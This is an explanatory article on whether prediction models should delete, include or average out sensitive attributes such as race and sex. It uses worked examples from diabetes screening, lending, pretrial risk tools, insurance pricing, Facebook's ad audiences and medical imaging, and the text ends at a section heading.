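# Deleting a sensitive input or modeling it: how each choice affects the fairness of AI predictions

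## What it means to delete, use or average out a sensitive input

Hospitals, banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to predict, for example, who has an undiagnosed disease or who will repay a loan. Race, sex and age often improve these predictions, but law or custom often keeps them out of the decisions. A developer can leave such a characteristic out of the model, put it in, or use it during training and then cancel its effect on each person's prediction. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different groups, disagree about which choice serves the people concerned.

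In screening for type 2 diabetes, a model that leaves out race and ethnicity can recommend testing the wrong patients. A test costs money and takes up a patient's time, so doctors want to test only people with some minimum chance of having the disease. Results from Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, suggest a cut-off of about 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, fitted risk models to about 18,000 adults from a US health survey, with and without race and ethnicity. Using only age and body mass index (BMI), the estimated risk for an Asian patient aged 30 with a BMI of 21.5 is 1.15%, too low for a test. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes, so this patient should expect to gain from a test, and the model that includes ethnicity recommends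 one. For a White patient aged 40 with a BMI of 20.5, the estimate without ethnicity is 1.9% but the real rate is 1.3%, so the model recommends a test even though the patient's risk is below the cut-off.

### Terms

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in a decision is legally or morally contested. Statistics cannot determine which characteristics are sensitive. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) assumes that someone else, for example a legislator, has already decided this, and notes that EU law requires gender-neutral insurance prices while many other jurisdictions let insurers use gender. The categories are also coarse. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults*, a study of members of a Californian health plan, found diabetes more common among Filipino and South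 Asian adults than among Chinese adults, so a model that uses only the category "Asian" groups together people with different risks.

An input is a column of data that a model uses to make predictions. It is a proxy if it carries information about the sensitive attribute. Where only one ethnic group speaks a certain language, a customer's native language is a proxy for ethnicity and has little direct bearing on insurance claims. A diabetes diagnosis is harder to classify because it predicts health costs directly but is also more common in some ethnic groups. Lindholm and colleagues, who give both examples, want to keep inputs like the diagnosis while preventing them from standing in for ethnicity. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes one way to detect a proxy, which is to add the sensitive attribute back into a regression and see whether the weight on the suspect input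 changes. If it does, the input had been partly substituting for the attribute. Sometimes no single input reveals the attribute but the remaining inputs together still do, which is called redundant encoding.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it can differ from the outcome that matters. Reid and O'Callaghan point out in *Ignorance isn't bliss* that a company that wants to predict who would do a job well usually has records only of whom it hired. In the diabetes survey, the label could be the result of a blood test, which everyone was given, or a doctor's past diagnosis, which people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have. A model that predicts diagnoses very well can therefore still underestimate disease. A systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters is called label bias.

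The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, derive theirs by weighing the cost of a test against the value of finding a case. If a test costs 1 unit and finding a case is worth 70, testing 70 people who each have a 1-in-70 risk costs 70 units and finds one case on average, so the programme breaks even. One in 70 is about 1.4%, near the threshold of 1.5%. A patient at that risk has no reason to prefer testing or not testing, and a wrong decision does more harm the further the patient's risk is from that point. Scarcity can change the threshold. When there are fewer donor kidneys than patients who would benefit, supply sets the threshold, and people just below it may lose a great deal.

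A score is calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 10% and 10 of them turn out to be ill, the score is calibrated for those 100 people overall. But suppose 50 of them come from one group, with 8 cases, and 50 from another, with 2. The actual rates are then 16% and 4%, so the predicted risk is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The diabetes score without ethnicity has this problem, which an overall check would miss.

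### Three ways to treat the attribute

Y is the outcome (1 if the person has the disease, 0 if not), A is the sensitive attribute and X is all the other inputs. E[Y|X] is the average of Y among people who have the same X.

A blind model neither trains on the attribute nor uses it to predict. The literature also calls this "fairness through unawareness". Its ideal prediction is

E[Y|X]

An aware model uses the attribute at both stages:

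E[Y|X,A]

An averaged model learns from the attribute but does not let a person's own value affect that person's prediction:

Σₐ E[Y|X,A=a] · P(A=a)

In the diabetes case, an analyst would run the aware model once for each ethnic group, holding the patient's age and BMI fixed, and then average the predictions, weighting each by the group's share of the population. Two patients with the same age and BMI would get the same score whatever their ethnicity. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind to remove proxy effects. Lindholm and colleagues later gave it a general probabilistic form and named the result the "discrimination-free price".

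The blind prediction turns out to be an average too. By the rules of conditional expectation,

E[Y|X] = Σₐ E[Y|X,A=a] · P(A=a|X)

The blind model differs from the averaged model only in its weights. The averaged model weights each group by P(A=a), the group's share of the whole population, while the blind model uses P(A=a|X), the group's share among people with this particular X. In the invented insurance portfolio that Lindholm and colleagues use, women are 45% of all customers but 85% of smokers. A blind price for smokers therefore puts 85% of its weight on women's claim rate, while an averaged price puts 45% there. The blind price includes a guess at the customer's gender based on smoking, even though gender was never entered.

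The two averages are easy to confuse. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) built "race-unaware" disease scores by averaging race-aware ones, but they weighted by each group's share among people with the same other risk factors, which reconstructs a blind model.

The formulas also show when the models agree. If the other inputs, X, carry no information about the attribute, P(A=a|X) equals P(A=a), and the blind and averaged models agree. If the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once X is known, all three models agree, so nobody gains or loses from deleting it. The debate is about cases where the attribute still improves the prediction and the other inputs partly reveal it.

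Measured by squared error, the aware model gives the best possible predictions from X and A together, and the blind model gives the best possible predictions from X alone. The averaged model also gives one prediction for each value of X, so it cannot be more accurate than the blind model in the population that both describe. Its predictions may not add up to the right total, so an insurer may have to rescale its prices. Unlike the blind model, it also requires someone to collect the attribute. It can fail when some combinations of X and A are missing from the data. For example, if one value of X is "attended a girls' college", there are no men from whom to estimate the male part of the average.

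### What "better for a group" can mean

Measures of fairness can conflict, as they do in lung cancer screening, where a CT scan is worthwhile above a risk of about 2%. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, applied a risk score that includes race to data from a US screening trial. The 2% rule selected 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people, which is unfair if fairness means selecting equal shares of each group. But bringing every group to 62% would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people from a risk of 1.2% and Black people only above about 2.6%. Black people with risks between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from, and many low-risk Asian and Hispanic people would get one that does them more harm than good.

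Another measure is the false negative rate. Among people who had lung cancer, the 2% rule missed 44% of Hispanic, 28% of Asian, 13% of White and 10% of Black people. Equalizing these rates at about 15% would again raise the threshold for Black people, to 2.3%, and lower it for Hispanic people, to 1.1%. If the risk estimates stay the same, changing the thresholds only trades some errors for others. A real improvement for Hispanic patients would require better information about which of them are at risk.

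These conflicts are partly mathematical. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sets out three standard criteria. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of decisions in every group. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups, among people who have the condition and among those who do not. Calibration by group requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in each group. When the condition is more common in one group than in another, an informative but imperfect model can meet at most one of the three. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must also add up to at least the difference between the groups' rates of the condition. If 5% of one group and 15% of another have a disease, the error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points, and all of the errors may fall on one group.

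A price can fail such tests even when the sensitive attribute adds nothing to the prediction. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the expected claim depends only on one permitted input, so blind, aware and averaged prices are identical. This price still violates demographic parity, equalized odds and a third criterion, which requires the distribution of claims at a given price to be the same in every group. It violates them because the sensitive attribute is correlated with the permitted input and with a second input that affects how widely claims vary. The price is still right on average for every group, so this failure is a poor reason to call it unfair.

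Net benefit measures what people gain from predictions, rather than comparing rates. It is the value of correct interventions minus the cost of all interventions, on one scale. If screening someone who has the disease is worth 1 unit and every screening costs 0.02 units, then screening 1,000 people who each have a 3% risk finds about 30 cases at a cost of 20 units, for a net benefit of about 10. More accurate predictions don't always increase net benefit. Correcting a patient's risk estimate from 4% to 6% is a large gain in accuracy, but if the threshold for screening is 2%, the patient would have been screened anyway and gains nothing.

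For screening, net benefit seems the most sensible measure, because patient and doctor want the same thing and a high score leads to help. In lending or criminal justice, the parties' interests compete. *Predictably unequal*, an article on clinical prediction, calls predictions in these settings "polar", meaning that one end of the scale leads to a decision the person would want to avoid. A high score may mean a higher interest rate or detention, so a model that underestimates a group's risk may benefit its members.

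Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found that pattern in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they rebuilt a blind model from the lender's inputs. They used the platform's estimates of applicants' race and gender estimates based on first names. The blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The researchers estimate that an aware model would cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, while approvals of women would rise by 1.5 points. Underestimated risk therefore gets Black borrowers more and cheaper loans, whereas it makes the Asian patient miss a useful test. But some of those extra loans will end in default, so the borrowers may not be better off overall.

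It is therefore more useful to ask which version of a specific model, blind, aware or averaged, leaves the affected group better off for a given attribute, use and measure. "Should a model use race?" is too broad to answer without those details.

Developers face a similar choice inside language models. A model's activations, the numbers it computes between a prompt and a reply, can encode a person's race or sex even when nobody has stated it, and developers can erase or weaken that signal much as an analyst deletes a column. Research on other kinds of model gives a reason for caution. In tests on tabular data and chest X-rays, Parikh and colleagues found that removing demographic information from a model's internal representations sometimes created new bias.

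## What deletion does to the weights on the other inputs

In a simple prediction model, each input has a weight, which is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. Deleting a sensitive attribute changes the weights on the remaining inputs. An input correlated with the attribute takes on part of the attribute's weight, so the attribute still affects people's scores indirectly. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

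### The formula and a worked example

Suppose the outcome depends on one ordinary input, X, and on the sensitive attribute, A:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂A + ε

The βs are the true weights and ε is chance variation unrelated to either input. Because X and A are correlated, X also gives a rough prediction of A:

A = α₀ + α₁X + v

An analyst who deletes A has only X to work with. Putting the second equation into the first shows what a regression on X alone will find:

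Y = (β₀ + β₂α₀) + (β₁ + β₂α₁)X + (ε + β₂v)

Deleting the attribute changes the weight on X from β₁ to β₁ + β₂α₁. The added term is the attribute's own weight, β₂, multiplied by how strongly X predicts the attribute, α₁. It disappears only if β₂ or α₁ is zero, and collecting more data does not shrink it. If β₂ and α₁ have opposite signs, the weight on X decreases instead of increasing.

Take an invented population of 1,000 people in two equal groups. X could be a past diagnosis or an address in a certain district; 80% of group 1 have it (X = 1) and 20% of group 0. Everyone's true risk is 0.10 + 0.10X + 0.10A, where A is 1 for members of group 1. That makes four kinds of people:

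| Group | X | People | True risk | Blind prediction | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The aware model reproduces the true risks. The blind model doesn't receive group membership, so it predicts one number for all 500 people with X = 1. Of these, 400 belong to group 1 and 100 to group 0, and their average risk is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28. Among the 500 people with X = 0, the proportions reverse, and the prediction is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.12. The blind model's weight on X is the difference between the two predictions, 0.16, compared with 0.10 in the aware model. Group 1 makes up 80% of people with X = 1 and 20% of people with X = 0, so α₁ is 0.60, and the formula also gives 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.16.

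Because the groups are equal in size, the averaged model predicts 0.25 for people with X = 1, halfway between 0.30 and 0.20, and 0.15 for people with X = 0. The difference is 0.10 again, so averaging has restored the true weight on X.

The average prediction for each group then looks like this:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware (equal to the truth) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
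| Blind | 0.248 | 0.152 | 0.096 |
| Averaged | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Averaging leaves a gap of 0.06 because X = 1 is 60 percentage points more common in group 1 and itself adds 0.10 to a person's risk. The proxy effect adds another 0.036 to the gap in the blind model. In a linear model, this extra gap equals β₂ times the share of the variation in A that the other inputs explain (here 0.36, the square of the 0.6 correlation between X and A).

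If the score sets an insurance premium, averaging is the best of the three methods for group 1, because its members pay for an average risk of 0.23 when their real average is 0.28. If the score sets something people want, such as hours of home nursing in proportion to need, averaging is the worst for group 1, because the same underestimate gives its members too few hours. Deletion ranks second for group 1 in both cases.

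The effect on decisions with a threshold is less predictable. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a score above 0.26. With the blind model, it refers the 400 members of group 1 who have X = 1, whose true risk is 0.30, but with the averaged model it refers nobody. If the threshold is 0.14, the clinic refers everyone with the averaged model, including the 100 members of group 1 with X = 0, who have a true risk of 0.20 and would not be referred with the blind model. A group's average score can fall while more of its members are referred, so it helps to compare the models at the threshold the clinic will use.

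The two models also distribute their errors differently. The blind model is off by only 0.02 for the 800 people who are typical of their group, but by 0.08 for the 200 who are not. For example, someone in group 0 with X = 1 gets a score of 0.28 against a true risk of 0.20, largely because X = 1 is typical of group 1. The averaged model is off by 0.05 for everyone. Its mean squared error is higher (0.0025 against 0.0016), but some people will think its even spread of error is fairer.

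### How large the effect is in court data

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) looked for these effects in tools that American courts and police use to predict crime or missed court dates. None of the eight common tools they reviewed uses race, and three also leave out some inputs correlated with it, such as education or neighborhood. They doubt that excluding more correlated inputs can work, since nearly every useful input is correlated with race in the United States and a tool without any of them would have almost nothing left to predict with.

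They tested this on 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom New York City courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013, predicting whether each man would miss a court date. A charge of driving under the influence lowers the predicted chance of missing court by 6.4 percentage points when the regression includes race, and by 7.2 points when it doesn't. The formula accounts for this 0.8-point difference. Black defendants were 3.5 points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same recorded inputs, and a charge of driving under the influence goes with a 22.3-point lower chance that the defendant is Black. Multiplying 0.035 by −0.223 gives −0.008. The model without race therefore predicts a slightly lower risk for these defendants because they are more likely to be white.

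Deleting race hardly changed most of the weights on the other inputs. Together, those inputs explain only 8.5% of the variation in race, so by the rule above the proxy effect adds about 0.3 points (3.5 × 0.085) to the average gap between Black and white defendants' predicted risk. The actual gap in missed court dates was 6 points. In these data, deleting race already removes most of what averaging would remove. Yang and Dobbie still report that averaging substantially reduces the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. Such a small average shift could change many decisions only if many defendants were close to the cut-off.

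People who object to proxies object to different things. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares a range of definitions. Under the loosest, any input correlated with the attribute is a proxy, so the whole weight on X would be in doubt. A narrower idea, which Tschantz calls substituting, applies when a model uses an input because the attribute is unavailable. In the worked example, X would have a weight of 0.10 even if the analyst kept A, and deleting A adds 0.06, which is the omitted-variable bias. Averaging should satisfy someone who objects to substituting, but not someone who thinks that X itself reflects past injustice and should have no weight.

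### Training with the attribute and then averaging it out

In a regression, the averaging method of Pope and Sydnor takes two steps. First, fit the regression with every input, including the sensitive attribute, so that each of the other weights is free of proxy effects. Second, when making predictions, replace each person's own value of the attribute with the population average, Ā:

Prediction = β̂₀ + β̂₁X + β̂₂Ā

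The hats mark estimated weights, and β̂₂Ā is the same for everybody. Pope and Sydnor were concerned with inputs such as zip codes and credit scores, which predict well but are contentious because they are correlated with race. Regulators usually respond by banning these inputs as well. Pope and Sydnor instead keep them and correct their weights. They argue that this removes proxy effects with less loss of accuracy than a ban.

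They tried it on a US program for people claiming unemployment insurance. *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (Coffey Communications, 2007) describes a 1993 law that requires the program to score claimants by how likely they are to use up their benefits, and to refer them to services that help people back into work. Referral brings an obligation as well as help, because Dickinson, Decker and Kreutzer point out that referred claimants must take part to stay eligible for benefits, with a few exceptions. If one group has a higher risk of running out of benefits than its other inputs suggest, averaging will send fewer of its members to these services. Whether they would gain from the services depends on how useful the services are, which the model cannot measure.

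Yang and Dobbie recommend the same two steps for courts and say they know of no tool that uses them. But in a footnote they quote an interim report from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which took nearly the same steps. The commission found that race and county predicted reoffending, held both constant while estimating the other weights, and then left them out of its proposed risk scale. Leaving out the race term makes everyone's score differ by the same constant from the score under Pope and Sydnor's method, so the ranking is the same.

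Many insurance pricing models are not simple sums, so the "discrimination-free" price of Lindholm and colleagues averages the aware model's predictions themselves. In their portfolio, women are 45% of customers but 85% of smokers. Suppose that female smokers cost the insurer 200 a year and male smokers cost 100. The blind price for a smoker is 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 100 = 185. The averaged price uses each sex's share of all customers instead, so it is 0.45 × 200 + 0.55 × 100 = 145. This reduces the overcharge to a male smoker from 85 to 45.

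However, the insurer now loses an average of 40 per smoker, because smokers still cost 185 on average. Non-smokers still pay 50, which doesn't offset the loss. The insurer has to raise prices, and if it raises them all in proportion, non-smokers of both sexes cover part of the loss. The worked example avoids this problem because its averaged predictions have the same overall mean as the true risks. Group membership there added 0.10 to everyone's risk, whereas gender here affects only smokers' costs. Machine-learning models learn many such interactions.

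Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, applied averaging to one of these models, using about 2.07 million US mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders had denied 9.5% of Hispanic and Latino applicants. Tenev randomly switched some of their approvals to denials, raising the rate to 19%, then trained a model to imitate the altered decisions. Because the added bias was known, Tenev could measure how much of it each method removed. With a cut-off that kept the overall denial rate the same as in the altered data, the model without ethnicity denied 17.3% of Hispanic and Latino applicants. Averaging over ethnicity lowered this to 13.5%. Deletion therefore removed about a fifth of the increase, and averaging removed nearly three-fifths.

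The proxy effect is much larger than in the New York data, probably because the added bias was large and the model could infer ethnicity from each applicant's county, income and type of property. The gain from averaging came mostly from moving the whole group relative to the cut-off, and little of it came from ranking applicants better. On a standard measure of how well a model separates the originally approved from the originally denied, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaging scored 0.770 for Hispanic and Latino applicants and deletion scored 0.765. Tenev gives no margins of error, so that difference may be noise.

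If a model adds up a separate curve for each input, developers can include race during training and then set its curve to zero before anyone uses the model. Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues (2023) suggest this shortcut in *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*. They built such models from 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the northwestern United States, but did not test them with race's curve set to zero.

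In pregnancy care, zeroing the race curves could easily hurt the people it is meant to protect. For severe maternal complications, the race curve was lowest for White patients and highest for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and those of multiple races, although some of the error bars overlap. If the curves are right, setting them to zero lowers the scores of the patients whose real risk is highest. A higher score could bring closer monitoring, so these patients could miss out on it, as in the home-nursing case.

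Setting a term to zero also differs slightly from averaging. These models add up log-odds, a scale on which the step from 1% to 2% is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%. If two groups of equal size have risks of 1% and 4%, their average risk is 2.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 2.0%. That difference could matter for complications that affect 1 or 2 births in 100. Bosschieter and colleagues also let their models include ten terms that each combine two inputs. If one of those terms includes race, setting only the race curve to zero leaves some of race's influence in place.

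### Predicting with everything and applying fairness at the decision

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue against building fairness into the predictions, as all of these methods try to do. They split an algorithm into a prediction function, which estimates the outcome, and a decision rule, which turns estimates into choices. They then imagine a "social planner", an ideal policymaker who cares both about choosing well and about equal outcomes for two groups. They prove that her concern for equality doesn't change how she trains the model. She gives it every input that helps to predict the outcome, including group membership, and pursues equality through the decision rule, for example by setting a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group.

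Discarding information can only narrow a decision maker's options, because she can average the aware model's predictions later but can't recover them from the averages. In the worked example, suppose a health service has 600 places on a prevention program for the 1,000 people, of whom 200 will fall ill. With aware predictions, it can fill the places with everyone whose risk is 0.20 or more and reach 160 of the 200. With blind or averaged predictions, it takes the 500 people with X = 1 and picks 100 of the others at random, which reaches about 152. If the service also wants to favor group 1, it can do so openly and see how many more cases it misses as a result.

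Rambachan and colleagues give the example of a government agency that wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group and has only past performance reviews to learn from. The reviews may be biased against that group. They would still train on the reviews, which help to rank applicants within each group, and correct for the bias by setting a different threshold. This works if the agency knows roughly how large the bias is and the reviews rank people within the group reasonably well.

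Private employers are a harder case because some of them may want to discriminate. Without algorithms, each extra characteristic that a regulator lets firms consider improves their predictions but also gives a prejudiced firm another way to screen people out. Rambachan and colleagues show that full disclosure of the data, the training procedure and the decision rule removes this trade-off. In their model, discrimination falls to zero because the regulator can then see which characteristics predict productivity, allow all of them, and require firms that face the same conditions to make the same choices.

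This second result depends on the assumption that the two groups are equally productive, on average, when their other characteristics are the same. In the worked example's notation, β₂ is zero for real productivity, so the attribute would add nothing to a good prediction. The result is a good argument for audits, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a private firm should use an attribute that does improve its predictions.

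The first result is stronger, and I see little objection to it in principle for a health service that wants to help the patients it scores. But it requires a decision rule that can treat groups differently. Where the law demands one threshold for everyone, as US lending law in effect does, the planner can't act on her concern for equality when making decisions, and altering the predictions may be her only option. The result also depends on someone carrying out the second step, and an unsupervised lender with a model that uses the sensitive input has more accurate predictions but no particular reason to correct for anything.

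### Objections to averaging

The averaged score is miscalibrated. In the worked example, 28% of the people with a score of 0.25 have the outcome, as do 12% of those with a score of 0.15. The blind score at least matches the outcome rate among all the people who share it. Averaging underestimates the risk of every member of group 1 by 5 percentage points and overestimates the risk of every member of group 0 by the same amount. An insurer can accept these errors if its prices cover its costs, since a price need not be a forecast. But a doctor who tells a patient that her risk is 25%, when the estimate from the data is 30%, has given her worse information than was available.

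Having to collect the attribute is a practical obstacle. US mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race and ethnicity, which made Tenev's experiment possible. Other lenders may have only estimates, as with the personal loans that Coots and colleagues audited. Errors in the attribute weaken the correction because the regression underestimates β₂ and leaves some of the excess weight on the other inputs. Collecting the attribute also carries legal risk, although Yang and Dobbie argue that courts should accept its use in training when it is not used to make the predictions.

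The correction is only as accurate as the fitted model. Yang and Dobbie illustrate their method with 100 invented defendants, for whom a criminal record has a weight of 71 percentage points without race in the model and 54 with it. They also propose fitting the model on white defendants only and applying those weights to everyone, because biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' records. In the same data, this gives a criminal record a weight of 67 points. Both results can hold only if the weight among Black defendants is about 38. The corrected weight of 54 therefore mixes the two groups' weights and is accurate for neither, which an analyst who assumed one weight for everybody would not notice.

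More flexible models can learn a separate pattern for each group, but averaging their predictions across groups gives more weight to the larger group. Hispanic and Latino applicants are 7.2% of Tenev's sample, so an averaged prediction is almost entirely the prediction for a non-Hispanic applicant. Among applicants whose debt payments exceed 80% of their income, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 80% of the rest, perhaps because those Hispanic and Latino applicants had strengths that the data do not record. An averaged model could unfairly reject a Hispanic or Latino applicant whom the aware model would approve.

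Tenev's remedy is to use the most favorable prediction across ethnicities instead of the average, so that the model denies only people it would deny whatever their ethnicity. On the mortgage data with random bias, this gave almost the same denial rate as averaging, 13.6%. It can also lead to loans that people can't repay, and it works badly when the bias comes in through a proxy. In a second experiment, Tenev put the extra denials in the neighborhoods with the most Hispanic and Latino residents, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. Using the most favorable prediction across ethnicities then left about two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic and Latino applicants in place, because applicants of every ethnicity in those neighborhoods had been treated badly. Averaging did much better, but only because Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity, which also removed county's legitimate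 predictive value. A lender with real data would have to suspect that location was the problem before it knew to average over county.

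## How a deleted attribute is recovered from the remaining data

In the New York court data, the other inputs explained only 8.5% of the variation in race, so deleting race removed most of its influence on the predictions. Richer data can reveal much more about a deleted attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe discrimination by redundant encoding as replacing an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. For example, deleting the fields for sex and "interested in men/women" from a man's Facebook profile leaves his friends list, and an informal study had found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. Dwork and colleagues add that such an encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists.

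### How weak proxies add up

Many weak proxies can combine to predict a deleted attribute accurately. Suppose two groups are equal in size and a company has a list of yes-or-no facts about each person, such as whether they follow a certain band. Each fact is true of 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, so guessing someone's group from one fact is right 60% of the time. If the facts are independent of each other within each group, every yes multiplies the odds that the person is in group 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every no divides them by 1.5. With 25 facts, a typical member of group 1 has 15 yeses and 10 noes. The five extra yeses give odds of 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Across both groups, guessing from the majority of each person's answers is right about 85% of the time with 25 facts and 98% of the time with 101.

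Real inputs overlap, so the hundredth usually adds less than this. A person's address, school and favorite supermarket may all reflect the same neighborhood. But sometimes two inputs reveal far more together than separately. In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) used hospital records of about 52,000 surgical patients that included height and "ideal body weight", a formula based on height and sex. Anyone who has both numbers can work out the patient's sex. When Tripathi and colleagues left sex out of their models, the differences between men's and women's average predicted risks persisted or even grew. Most of this was probably because men and women had different operations and health problems, which a model can use directly without inferring sex. The differences shrank greatly when the researchers compared men and women with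 similar records.

Redundant encoding also determines how much deletion can achieve. The more the remaining inputs reveal about the deleted attribute, the more a blind prediction is weighted toward the person's own group, and the closer it comes to the aware prediction. If those inputs reveal the attribute completely and there is enough data to learn the pattern, deleting it neither helps nor harms.

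### Facebook's audience tool

A lawsuit against Facebook created an unusual chance to test deletion in a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people, such as their customers, and find other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in March 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job ads. This version ignores users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and "interested in" field, but can still use their country, region, profession, field of study and online behavior.

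Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of people and compared the audiences they built. To test gender, they drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from all women to all men, and paid to show each resulting audience the same ad for a search engine. With the all-women list, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. With the all-men list, men made up more than 99% and more than 95%, respectively. Given a list of people aged 18 to 24, both tools built audiences with an average age of about 22.

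Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers had to estimate it. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, and then used Facebook's reach estimates to see how many people from much larger lists of Black and white voters were in each audience:

| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
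| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The gap between Black and white voters is no smaller with the new tool in this test, but it was slightly smaller when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race. Most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter records, so the racial makeup of the full audiences is unknown.

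An all-women list is an extreme test, because the tool looks for what the people on a list have in common, and here that was mainly their gender. The result shows how well online behavior encodes gender, but few advertisers have such a list. The researchers also ran a more realistic test, acting as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They used Facebook as the employer and generated every possible "@fb.com" address with two to five letters before the "@", about 11,000 of which matched real users. When they ran a job ad through the new tool, 88% of the people who saw it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of viewers, compared with 15% for the random audience. Some of this skew may have come through profession, which the settlement lets the tool use.

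The audience tool is only part of the system, because Facebook then chooses which members of an audience see each ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that, within one roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people shown an ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those shown an ad for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

The US government later focused on who actually sees the ads. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* that Facebook's parent company would stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Meta also agreed to build a system to reduce race and sex differences between an advertiser's chosen audience and the people who see the ad. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found in tests with real ads that this system reduces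 the differences but raises the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people see an ad on the same budget. An alternative method in the same evaluation avoided this side effect, reaching more people in every group at a lower cost.

### Race in medical images

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a medical scan, even though the scan has no race field and radiologists generally believe that they can't tell race from one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also worked on scans from hospitals that had not supplied the training images.

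Gichoya and colleagues found no proxy that could explain this. Body mass index alone scored 0.55, and patients' diagnoses scored no more than 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Networks could still predict race after the researchers removed information about bone density, and even after they filtered the images until no anatomy was visible. In most cases, networks predicted race nearly as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Blurring the images reduced the score to between 0.64 and 0.72, still better than chance, and would presumably also make them less useful for diagnosis.

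Gichoya and colleagues call this an enormous risk for every use of AI in medical imaging. I think this claim goes further than their experiments, which trained networks to predict race. Training a network to detect pneumonia favors using race only if race helps predict the pneumonia labels. But they cite earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which models that received only chest X-rays wrongly labeled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Use of race could explain that difference, but so could errors in the labels.

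Later work suggests that the signal depends on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. At least in these videos, the networks seemed to infer race from ordinary proxies, in this case known confounders that are more common in some racial groups than in others.

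Finding patterns that experts miss can also help patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives the example of networks that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel, which could help reduce unexplained racial differences in pain. When a network can recover race from an image, developers should compare its errors across groups before they try to remove anything. Parikh and colleagues found that removal can itself create bias.

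### Stripping the attribute out of every other input

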